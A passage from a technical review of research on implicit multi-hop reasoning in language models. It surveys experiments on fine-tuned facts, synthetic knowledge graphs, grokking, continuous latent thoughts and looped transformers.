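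*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found direct evidence of such a mismatch. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts about known subjects, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models reproduced the new facts almost perfectly and usually gave the second fact correctly too. Yet Qwen2.5 7B answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 54% for the same chains with their original facts. Sometimes the models answered "Japan" instead of naming its head of state.

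Shi then looked at the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person. In the unedited model, layers from the middle of the network onward use the information about the bridge entity at this position. Fine-tuning did not move the state there closer to the model's normal representation of the new country. Shi took that normal representation from the sentence "This is about Japan" and patched it in. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. Patching in the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

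So the second lookup still works in these models, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't give it the input it needs. Shi also added a training objective that moves the bridge phrase towards the model's normal representation of the new entity, which raised Qwen's score on the original questions to 71% without any two-hop training examples. The objective uses phrases very like those in the test questions, so this is a targeted repair, not evidence that models generally learn to combine new facts. Because Shi's bridges are familiar entities, the experiment explains failures with facts like Nadia's better than failures with Russ and Hay.

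Balesni and colleagues argued that models store fine-tuned and pretrained facts in similar ways, citing the trouble models have reversing both kinds. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer when asked who or what B is. But both kinds can be hard to reverse and still differ in how well they combine. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) makes a related distinction between "active" facts, which support further inferences, and "inert" facts, which a model can recall but not generalise from in a given task. A model's failure to combine newly fine-tuned facts is therefore weak evidence about what it can do with facts that appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data.

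### Stating the combinations during pretraining

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the problem lies only in fine-tuning by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer, a place of work, one friend and one enemy. The training data contains five differently worded biographies of each person.

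The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friends and enemies. For the first group only, the pretraining text also included statements that combine two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." Some versions named the friend and others didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

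Without the combined statements, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and 1% of two-hop questions. The combined statements had very different effects on the two groups:

| Combined statements added to pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, exposed group | Two-hop accuracy, other group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that don't | 54% | 1% |
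| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, also as database-style records | 76% | 1% |

Forgetting alone can't explain the second group's score. Adding combined statements made the model worse at recalling single facts about these people, but even when it recalled both facts correctly, it never answered the two-hop question correctly. A model with a Llama-style design gave much the same results.

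Karmim and colleagues conclude that implicit multi-hop reasoning requires exposure to combined facts during pretraining. However, the exposed group's scores may not reflect reasoning at all. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they drew the combined statements in pretraining from the whole exposed group, including the people in the test. A model that has read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford can answer the question by recalling that sentence. This would also explain why sentences that name the friend didn't help by themselves, since they don't have the same form as the question. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues themselves suggest that the model learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable method.

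The claim that exposure is necessary also conflicts with the result for Nadia and Scala, at least if it applies to every entity in a chain. Llama had never seen a combined statement about Nadia but had probably seen many about Scala, so exposure may matter mainly for the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in small models trained on artificial facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) found signs that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to use it in latent two-hop questions.

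Karmim and colleagues doubt that larger models would behave differently, because GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters also scored 1% on the second group. That range of sizes is too narrow to rule out a difference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports the first signs of latent two-hop reasoning in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of general text. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions about real facts.

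### Training a model to reason over its stored facts

One remedy is to add combined statements to the training data. Another is to train the model to write out its reasoning about the facts it has stored. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper uses "latent generalization" to mean drawing conclusions that follow from the training documents but don't appear in them, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

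Their facts are structured like ordinary knowledge about categories, for example that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, but use invented words. The model learned two separate sets of 350 categories, each from 7,140 documents. The two sets share no names, and many of their properties are of different kinds. The researchers applied their remedies only to the first set, so results on the second show whether an improvement carries over to facts the model has only read.

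For the first remedy, they generated more training data by putting the whole dataset in a model's prompt and having it write out further conclusions. For the second, they showed Gemini a few examples of useful reasoning, in which it recalls relevant facts and checks possible answers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 974 questions, rewarding right answers. They also used reinforcement learning on the models without CoT, so that it alone couldn't account for the difference.

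A question could have several valid answers, and the model had to list them all. The main score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of listed answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of right answers that the model lists:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Since some valid answers appeared in the training documents, a model could get a fair F1 score without drawing any new conclusion. The researchers therefore also measured recall on only the answers the documents did not state, and the results were similar.

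On questions that required combining two facts, the model that reasoned in text did much better than the one given additional training data. On the first set of categories, the reasoning model did about as well as a model that had all the documents in its prompt. It did nearly as well on the second set, where the additional data gave no measurable benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. The additional data helped only with the facts it covered, much as Karmim and colleagues' combined statements helped only with the exposed group.

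This success shows that Gemini had stored the facts well enough to draw the right conclusions from them. Because it wrote out the intermediate steps, the result doesn't show that it can combine the facts internally. The models without CoT lacked a way to combine the facts within a forward pass, and rewarding them for right answers didn't provide one.

Written reasoning helped much less when the model had to reverse a single fact. In another experiment, Gemini learned which description went with each fictional celebrity's name, and then had to give the name when shown a description. Without written reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model listed celebrities it could remember and compared each one's description with the question. Each check uses the fact in the direction the model learned it, but the method works only if the model thinks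 of the right name and recalls its description correctly. The reasoning model was only occasionally right on its first attempt, far less often than a model with the documents in its prompt.

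## Models trained from scratch on artificial knowledge graphs

Even when a model is fine-tuned on invented facts, its earlier training has already shaped its layers in unknown ways. Training a model from random weights on a small set of artificial facts removes this influence.

### Facts as links

Such a world is a graph whose points are entities and whose links are single facts. A link labelled "teacher" from Jennifer to William stands for the fact that William is Jennifer's teacher. Two links in a row give a derived fact. If William's boss is Emma, then the boss of Jennifer's teacher is Emma. For a head entity *h*, a bridge entity *b*, an answer *t* and two relations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the rule is:

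(*h*, *r*₁, *b*) and (*b*, *r*₂, *t*) ⟹ (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *t*)

The model reads *h*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ and has to produce *t* at once.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced a graph that several later studies reuse. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 outgoing links to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. Entities and relations are meaningless tokens, so a model can't guess an answer from a name.

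The training data includes all 40,000 single facts, but its derived facts are built from only 38,000 of them, the "used" facts. The other 2,000 are the "unused" facts. A model that has learned the general rule should be able to combine both kinds, since it has also learned all the single facts.

### Generalisation long after a perfect fit

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. In their main experiment, the training data contained about 274,000 derived facts, or 7.2 for every fact used to derive them. Combining those underlying facts could produce roughly 722,000 derived facts, so most of the possible combinations were not in the training data.

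After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training data right, but it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of used facts. When Wang and colleagues kept training it, accuracy on these combinations slowly rose to almost 100%, which took around 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. On combinations of unused facts, the model did not improve even after 2 million steps.

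Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two ways to fit the data. The model can memorise all the single and derived facts, about 314,000 items in this case, or it can store the single facts twice, once for each hop, and derive the rest, which takes at most 80,000 items. Memorising is faster to learn, but training also penalises large weights, which in the long run favours the method that stores fewer items. When they strengthened this penalty, the model generalised sooner, as expected if this explanation is right.

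Generalisation also came sooner when Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of derived to single facts, which gives the model more to memorise. With 18 derived facts per used fact, the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. At that ratio, though, the training data contains about 95% of the possible combinations. Enlarging the graph at a fixed ratio had no such effect, so they conclude that the mix of facts matters more than the amount of data.

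### One lookup after another

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to see how the finished model works. By layer 5, the state at the position of the first relation represents the bridge entity, and the state at the position of the second relation still represents that relation. The layers above combine the two and look up the answer.

The logit lens revealed the bridge entity in layer 5 even before the model generalised, but patching the state at that stage of training had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew as accuracy on new combinations improved. The early model evidently represented William as Jennifer's teacher but answered from memory without using that information.

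The way the trained model works also explains why it fails on unused facts. The upper layers do the second lookup, because the bridge entity isn't available any earlier, so they need their own copy of the second fact. During training, they acquire copies only of facts that serve as the second hop in some derived example. The model stores an unused fact only in its lower layers, so it can recall the fact but can't use it as a second hop. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the first half of the process still works for unused facts, since layer 5 represents the right bridge entity and relation.

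Wang and colleagues got a different result with a comparison task. They assigned 1,000 entities values for attributes such as age, then trained a model to state whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. They again kept some of the single facts out of the derived examples, and the model again generalised late, but this time it also generalised to the facts left out of those examples.

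The difference is that neither lookup depends on the other's result. The lower layers find both ages in parallel, at the positions of the two entities, and the upper layers only compare them. The model needs only one copy of each fact and finds unused facts in the same place as used ones.

In a harder version, the training data never stated the ages of the tested entities. The model had to infer them from comparisons with other entities, and it answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, were given the facts in their prompts and did little or no better than guessing. So a small transformer can draw complex conclusions from stored facts without writing out its reasoning. It struggles specifically with chains in which one lookup needs the result of another.

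### A fact has to appear in its second-hop role

In Wang and colleagues' test of unused facts, both facts in each question were unused, so the test couldn't show which hop caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately on a graph of the same size. The model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training data, then learned to answer questions that combined used facts in new ways. Much later, it learned to answer questions with an unused first fact and a used second fact. It never learned to answer questions in which the second fact was unused.

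Ye and colleagues then took some of the used facts and removed every training example in which they served as the second hop. These facts still appeared in training on their own and as first hops. The model failed on new questions that needed one of them as the second hop, while its performance on other questions didn't change. A fact therefore has to appear as the second hop during training, not just somewhere in a derived example, as one would expect if the upper layers need their own copy.

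The single facts mattered less, since a model trained only on derived facts still generalised to new combinations, although it took longer.

Ye and colleagues also ran a patching test. Suppose Jennifer's teacher is William, and one question asks for the boss of Jennifer's teacher while another asks for the mentor of Adam's tutor. If an internal state from the first question represents William, inserting it into the second should make the model name William's mentor, who is not the answer to either question. The test succeeded mainly at the position of the first relation in the middle layers, and only after the model had begun to generalise. This is strong evidence that the model computes and uses the bridge entity, which is William in this example.

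During memorisation, the same test almost always failed, although the logit lens could read the bridge entity from that state in 92% of cases. Later, different facts that lead to the same entity began to produce similar states, so the upper layers could process them in the same way.

The third stage depends on this consistency. A transformer reads from left to right, so its state at the first relation is the same whether or not a second relation follows. Learning a single fact therefore shapes the state that the first hop of a longer question uses. States from unused facts gradually move towards those that used facts produce for the same entity. This failed when Ye and colleagues removed the used single facts from training. It also failed when used facts made up 50% of all single facts, but worked at 80%.

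Ye and colleagues call the success with unused first facts "illusory" and say the model "cheats" by relying on this similarity. That seems too harsh, because a method that works in two steps should represent William the same way however it found him. Their experiments do show that the ability is fragile, which is a different criticism.

With three hops, the model could again handle an unused fact only in the first hop. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also reached the third stage on the two-hop data, but its accuracy there fluctuated a lot.

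### What each extra hop costs

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training models need for two, three and four hops. Their larger graph has 500 people in five levels of 100. Each person below the top level has 20 links to people in the level above, one for each relation, such as teacher or advisor. Every question starts with someone in the bottom level.

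The number of possible questions is 100 × 20ᵏ for *k* hops, because there are 100 starting people and 20 choices of relation at each hop. A 12-layer GPT-2 model trained from random weights needed the following amounts of data:

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set | Accuracy on new questions | Accuracy with the next smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
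| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (100,000 questions) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% (1,000,000 questions) |

Each extra hop multiplied the training data needed by about ten. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, though they have only three data points on each of two graphs and tried few training set sizes. The share of possible questions included in the training set fell from a half to an eighth, so the model also had to generalise to far more unseen questions. Still, 2 million examples is a lot for learning to chain about 8,000 links.

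The amount of training data a model needs depends mainly on the number of possible combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Each question still required combining four facts, but the restriction left only 40,000 possible questions.

The order of training also greatly affects how much data a model needs. The researchers trained another model on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions. It reached 100% on four-hop questions with 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million, or 232,000 examples in total counting the easier questions. When they mixed the same easier questions in from the start, the model still needed 2 million four-hop examples. Much of the need for data therefore comes from the difficulty of learning all the lookups at once.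 In the staged training, the model learned the first lookup and then built the later ones on it.

Using patching, Yao and colleagues showed that the fully trained four-hop model works through the chain in order. They replaced the model's internal states with those from questions that differed in only one entity along the chain. Changing the first entity had an effect mainly in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later entities in deeper layers.

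This process needs more layers for longer chains. On a smaller graph, Yao and colleagues varied the number of layers:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

They also prove a lower bound. For a transformer with *L* layers, *H* attention heads, *d* numbers in each hidden state and *p* bits per number,

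*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity, and the bound holds for the hardest sets of relations, not for every set. The bound is also extremely loose. Its denominator is about 1.2 million for the 12-layer model, which has 12 heads, 768 numbers per state and 16 bits per number, so a single layer would satisfy the bound for any chain in these experiments. The theorem shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops if everything else stays fixed, but the measured accuracies are much better evidence about chains of two to four hops.

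The levels in the graph make the task easier in one respect. A link from the second level to the third can only be the second hop, so the model never has to use a familiar fact in a new role. Yao and colleagues' high scores are for new combinations of facts the model had already used, so they don't conflict with the failures Ye and colleagues found.

### Why the upper layers fail

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of the asymmetry between the hops. They used the same kind of graph as Wang and colleagues and trained an eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps. Their four test sets cover every combination of used and unused facts:

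| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Used | 100% |
| Unused | Used | over 80% |
| Used | Unused | almost zero |
| Unused | Unused | almost zero |

The model had learned all the single facts, so missing facts don't explain the failures in the last two rows. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model processes "William's boss", its lower layers find Emma, and the upper layers only have to convert the representation of Emma into the output token. Training on that single fact therefore never teaches the upper layers to start from William and look up his boss.

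Several experiments support this account. For single facts, a linear function could predict the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, which suggests that little computation remained after that layer. The prediction was much less accurate for two-hop questions. When Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention between the relevant tokens in layers 6 to 8, recall of single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers had the opposite effect.

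In the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the failure. They took the trained model's internal representations of entities and relations, arranged them to express the unused single facts, and fed them directly into the upper layers. They then trained those layers to produce the right answers, without showing the model any two-hop question that involved an unused fact. Accuracy on both failing test sets improved substantially after fewer than 8,000 additional steps. The upper layers had been able to learn these facts, but ordinary training had not presented them in a form those layers could use.

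Sharing parameters between the lower and upper layers also largely removes the failure in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports success with the same approach. Written reasoning works too. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier researchers reached nearly 100% with two unused facts by training a model to write out the bridge entity.

### Whether partial generalisation is a shortcut

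A model that has only memorised its training examples relies on an extreme shortcut, but the fully trained model uses a valid two-step procedure that should not be called a shortcut. It computes the bridge entity, and patching shows that its answer depends on that entity. It fails when the second fact was not used in the two-step training examples, because that fact is missing from the layers that perform the second step.

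In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) explain similar behaviour less generously, as pattern matching. A model can treat two phrases, such as "Jennifer's teacher" and "Adam's tutor", as interchangeable if they have led to the same answer whenever the rest of the question was the same. If it has seen the answer for the mentor of Adam's tutor, it can then give the same answer for the mentor of Jennifer's teacher. Chang and colleagues define the "coverage" of pattern matching as all the questions that such substitutions can reach from the training data.

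In their two-hop task, accuracy on new questions rose with the number of examples that supported a substitution, but stayed at chance outside the coverage. The model also represented phrases with the same intermediate value in similar ways, much as Ye and colleagues found. Pattern matching in this sense and computing a bridge entity can therefore be the same process. The definition is still useful because it lets researchers predict where a model will fail from the training data alone.

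Some models pass two-hop tests without using the bridge entity that links the two facts. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts and on examples in which the model repeats the name of a bridge entity. The repetition links the name as an output to the same name as an input. Balesni and colleagues suspected that this link was missing for their invented spouses. Models trained this way could answer two-hop questions without having trained on any. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the repetition examples are necessary.

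But the models Lin and colleagues studied relied largely on a direct association between the head entity and the answer. In their simplest task, each head entity has only one first relation, so the head alone determines the answer. With more first relations, the same head can lead to several bridge entities, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose from one to nine. The association fits the definition of a shortcut, although the models had never seen the answers they produced.

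Even late generalisation doesn't prove that a model works in steps. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with shared layers and added derived examples in which the previously unused facts served as second hops. Accuracy on the test questions rose late in training, as in grokking, but the logit lens didn't detect the bridge entity in the middle layers. On its own, this is weak evidence against stepwise reasoning, because Ye and colleagues showed that a model can use states that the lens can't detect.

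He and colleagues then taught their models 2,000 new single facts. The model without a visible bridge memorised these facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. A model with a visible bridge could immediately use a new fact as the first hop, but it still failed when the new fact was the second hop, despite its shared layers. Accuracy on the original test questions could not have shown this difference.

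### From small graphs to large pretrained models

These experiments may explain why Llama could link Nadia to Scala's creator but could not link Russ to Hay's birthplace when the facts came from separate documents. Pretraining text probably uses the facts about Scala in many ways, while Hay's birthplace resembles an unused second fact in the small models. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that Llama's upper layers contain the facts about Scala and lack those about Hay.

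A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues found that bigger models learned in fewer steps but generalised to the same kinds of question as smaller ones. Yao and colleagues found that the data needed still grew steeply with each hop in GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters. A version that started from pretrained weights also needed 200,000 examples for three hops and 2 million for four on the larger graph. All of these models are very small by current standards.

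Real text also has a different mix of facts. Zhang and colleagues report that the facts in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, yield only about 0.5 derived facts per single fact, and they put the minimum for late generalisation at about 5.4. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) describes experiments that added generated facts to the benchmark and trained an eight-layer model from scratch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the additions raised the ratio to 6.25, and the model then generalised to new combinations of used facts but not to questions in which both facts were unused.

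The ratio in one benchmark is weak evidence of the ratio in a whole pretraining corpus. Ye and colleagues think connected facts probably outnumber isolated ones there, but they didn't measure this. Large models also learn facts from many differently worded documents. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance for large models, because those models have much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently.

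Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". When fine-tuning enabled a model to answer the full two-hop question, it also made the author's birthplace a more likely completion of the shortened prompt. They take this as evidence that the model links the novel directly to the city. But a novel has no birthplace, so the model may treat the prompt as a question about the author and look up both facts. The result therefore doesn't show which route the model uses.

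Researchers could run a better test with an open training corpus. They could sort well-known facts by whether the corpus ever uses them as the second step of a longer inference, then compare two-hop accuracy for the two groups. If large models have the same limitation as the small ones, accuracy should depend much more on how the corpus uses the second fact than on how it uses the first.

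## Models built to reason in hidden states: continuous thoughts and looped layers

Small transformers often fail at a second lookup because the upper layers, which perform it, have no copy of the fact they need. Two newer designs send the first result back through the same layers without writing any words. One feeds a hidden state into the model as if it were the next token. The other runs a stack of layers several times before the model produces a token.

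### Continuous thoughts

Written reasoning passes results from one forward pass to the next as tokens, and a single token carries far less information than the hidden state it came from. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skipped the token. Their method, Coconut, feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input, and they call this vector a continuous thought. For a question with *n* tokens and *k* thoughts, the model's inputs are

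*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ₙ), *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₖ

where *e*(*x*) is the usual list of numbers for token *x*, *h*₁ is the final hidden state at the end of the question, and each later *h* is the final state that the model computes from the previous one. After a set number of thoughts, the model goes back to ordinary text and answers.

Each thought adds a full pass through the network. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so six thoughts increase the longest chain of layers leading to the answer from 12 to 84. Every stored fact is also available again on each pass, as with written steps.

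Nobody knows the right continuous thought for a given step, so Hao and colleagues start from written solutions. They train the model on ordinary CoT, then replace the first written step with one or two thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in text. The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought need not encode the step it replaced, and the model can ignore the thoughts if it has another way to predict the rest.

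A related method, CODI, trains two models side by side, one that writes out its reasoning and one that uses continuous thoughts. It pushes the second model's hidden state at one key token towards the corresponding state in the first (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says the aim is for the continuous thoughts to inherit the stepwise structure of the written solution.

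### Looped layers

A looped transformer keeps the usual input but applies the same stack of layers *f* to it *R* times:

*h*⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = *f*(*h*⁽ʳ⁾), for *r* = 0, 1, …, *R* − 1

Here *h*⁽ʳ⁾ stands for the hidden states of all the tokens after *r* rounds. Running four layers for eight rounds gives a depth of 32 layers with the weights of only four. If the model finds the bridge entity in one round, it can look up the second fact in the next round with the same weights that store it, so it doesn't need a second copy of the fact.

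Coconut adds new positions after the question and leaves the question's hidden states unchanged, whereas a looped model reprocesses every token in every round. An engineer can also make a looped model run more rounds after training without changing its weights.

### What the thoughts contribute

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on ProsQA, a puzzle they designed to require search. A ProsQA problem lists statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The model has to find a path of three to six links among many dead ends. All the models in this table started from pretrained GPT-2:

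| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with meaningless "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Thoughts, but no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut beat written chain of thought on ProsQA by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to breadth-first search, in which the model follows several paths at once and drops those that lead nowhere. In one example problem, they made the model switch to words after one continuous thought, and its most probable category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is on a different branch. A model that writes its steps could not have switched in this way, because it would have committed to a branch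 at the first word.

The paper's results fit this explanation poorly. A model trained in the same stages but without continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so the staged training accounts for nearly all of the gain. Continuous thoughts matter much more on arithmetic, where they add 10 points over pause tokens.

Later studies removed some or all of the thoughts from trained models and found the same difference between tasks. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the thoughts short, Coconut and CODI usually gave the same answer with no thoughts on ProsQA and an easier logic dataset. On arithmetic, the models generally needed half to two-thirds of their thoughts to reach the same answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all six thoughts. Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA went from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. On arithmetic, Coconut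 fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%.

Coconut's fall to 7.7% probably overstates how much the thoughts contribute. That score is well below the 16.5% that GPT-2 reaches when trained only on questions and answers, so some of the loss must come from testing the model under conditions that were absent from its training.

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the signs of breadth-first search in a model that uses pause tokens and doesn't feed hidden states back as input. The signs were just as clear in that model, so the continuous thoughts don't produce them.

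The same problem affects evidence from arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to look for the steps of a correct solution in the thoughts, and counted any number given in the question as found. They recovered a complete solution for 93% of Coconut's right answers and 71% of CODI's, but for only 36% and 24% of the wrong ones. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in at most 7% of the right answers, even with five tries each. They conclude that these models probably solve such problems in the expected steps. But Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results even more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, so a model may not use a number that can be read from its hidden states.

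Aswal and colleagues got firmer evidence from patching. They ran the models on one arithmetic problem and inserted all the thoughts from a second. In Coconut and CODI, this moved the output strongly towards the second problem's answer. Patching had no such effect on ProsQA. The arithmetic thoughts therefore contain information that the answer depends on, but the test doesn't show that each thought contains one step.

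### A planted cue

A model that ignores its thoughts may still use a sound method in its ordinary layers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested more directly for shortcuts by planting one in the training data. They took open-ended multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA dataset and had GPT-4o write a passage of at least 400 words about each answer, without revealing that it was the answer. They then used Coconut to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on the questions together with these passages. A model can do well on such data by naming whatever the passage is about.

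| Test questions | Accuracy after training without passages | Accuracy after training with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about the right answer | just over 60% | close to 100% |
| No passage | just over 60% | 13% |
| Passage about a wrong answer | just over 60% | nearly 0% |

The model trained with passages learned the shortcut and lost most of its ability to answer without it. Zhang and colleagues didn't give a CoT model the same training, so their experiment can't support their conclusion that Coconut encourages shortcut learning.

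Zhang and colleagues compare the model only with itself at an earlier point in training. During the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the model still wrote out all its steps. After that epoch, about 20% of its errors on questions with a misleading passage followed the passage. From the second epoch onwards, nearly all of them did. They attribute this change to the continuous thoughts, which entered training in the second epoch. But by then the model had also seen the cue twice as often. Their schedule replaces only the first of up to six written steps in the second epoch, so most of the reasoning was still in text when the change occurred. Training a CoT model for the same six epochs would have shown whether continuous thoughts were responsible.

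A second experiment has the same gap. When 75% of the right answers in a multiple-choice training set were option C, the Coconut model chose C in about 70% of its errors on a balanced test, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training. Training on such data rewards any model for guessing C when it is unsure.

Zhang and colleagues compared CoT with continuous thoughts by swapping each between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Swapping the CoT lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 63% to 43%, while swapping the thoughts left it at 61%. For this test, though, they had fine-tuned the model on ProntoQA, the easier logic dataset on which Coconut hardly needs its thoughts. Such training does little to teach the model to put anything useful for an exam in its thoughts.

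### Search beyond the training depth

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, did train a CoT model on the same problems as the others. They built an extended version of ProsQA and trained five variants of a small four-layer transformer on it, all from random weights:

- The direct model answers at once.
- The CoT model writes out the shortest path and then answers. It trains on both.
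- The pause model gets six copies of a meaningless token before it answers.
- The full-latent model gets six continuous thoughts and can still attend to the question when it answers.
- The bottleneck-latent model also gets six thoughts but has to answer from them alone.

Neither latent model was given a written path. All five models were trained on 400,000 problems with paths of three to six links, and Cheng and Zhang then tested them on paths of seven to twelve links.

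On paths of lengths seen in training, both latent models were nearly perfect, the pause model was close behind, and the CoT model also did well. On longer paths, the latent models still did best and the CoT model did worst, below even the direct model.

Cheng and Zhang traced the failures to cues in the training graphs. The right candidate tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one because of how ProsQA's graphs are made. To test the effect of this imbalance, they built pairs of problems with the same path and answer, and redirected one or two irrelevant links so that the right candidate had fewer incoming links in one version and more in the other. The direct and pause models did much worse when the right candidate had more incoming links. The latent models' performance changed far less, and the CoT model's hardly changed.

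The CoT model also used a shortcut, relying on a surface cue to write a step that looks like reasoning. It has to choose a branch in its first step, and it tended to choose ones with few incoming and many outgoing links, which in training usually led to the right candidate. When Cheng and Zhang reversed that pattern, the model chose the wrong branch more often and then gave the wrong answer. The other four models were largely unaffected.

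To find out what the latent models did instead, Cheng and Zhang swapped two links in a graph so that the other candidate became the right one. They ran the model on both versions and moved a single thought from one run to the other. If a model searches outwards from the starting point, a swap near the start should affect early thoughts, and a swap further along should affect only later ones. The bottleneck model showed this pattern clearly, the full-latent model less clearly, and the pause model not at all. Since six thoughts were enough for twelve links, one thought must often cover more than one link. This is a valid parallel method, like combining moves in pairs.

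The comparison is somewhat unfair to the CoT model. On the longer problems it must write more steps than it ever wrote in training, while the latent models use six thoughts for every problem. The long test graphs also come from a different generator, which lays out two separate chains and adds side branches, so they differ from the training graphs in layout as well as depth. The tests with matched pairs avoid this objection and are better evidence that the latent models rely less on surface cues.

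### Looping and facts never used in combination

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Harsh Kohli and colleagues at Ohio State University tested whether looping fixes the second-hop failure. Their graph has the same dimensions as Wang and colleagues', and each test question combines two of its unused facts.

A four-layer model never learned to answer the questions when it ran once. It learned after about 7,000 epochs when it ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same depth as four layers run twice, failed however long it trained. The looped model's success must therefore come from reusing its weights.

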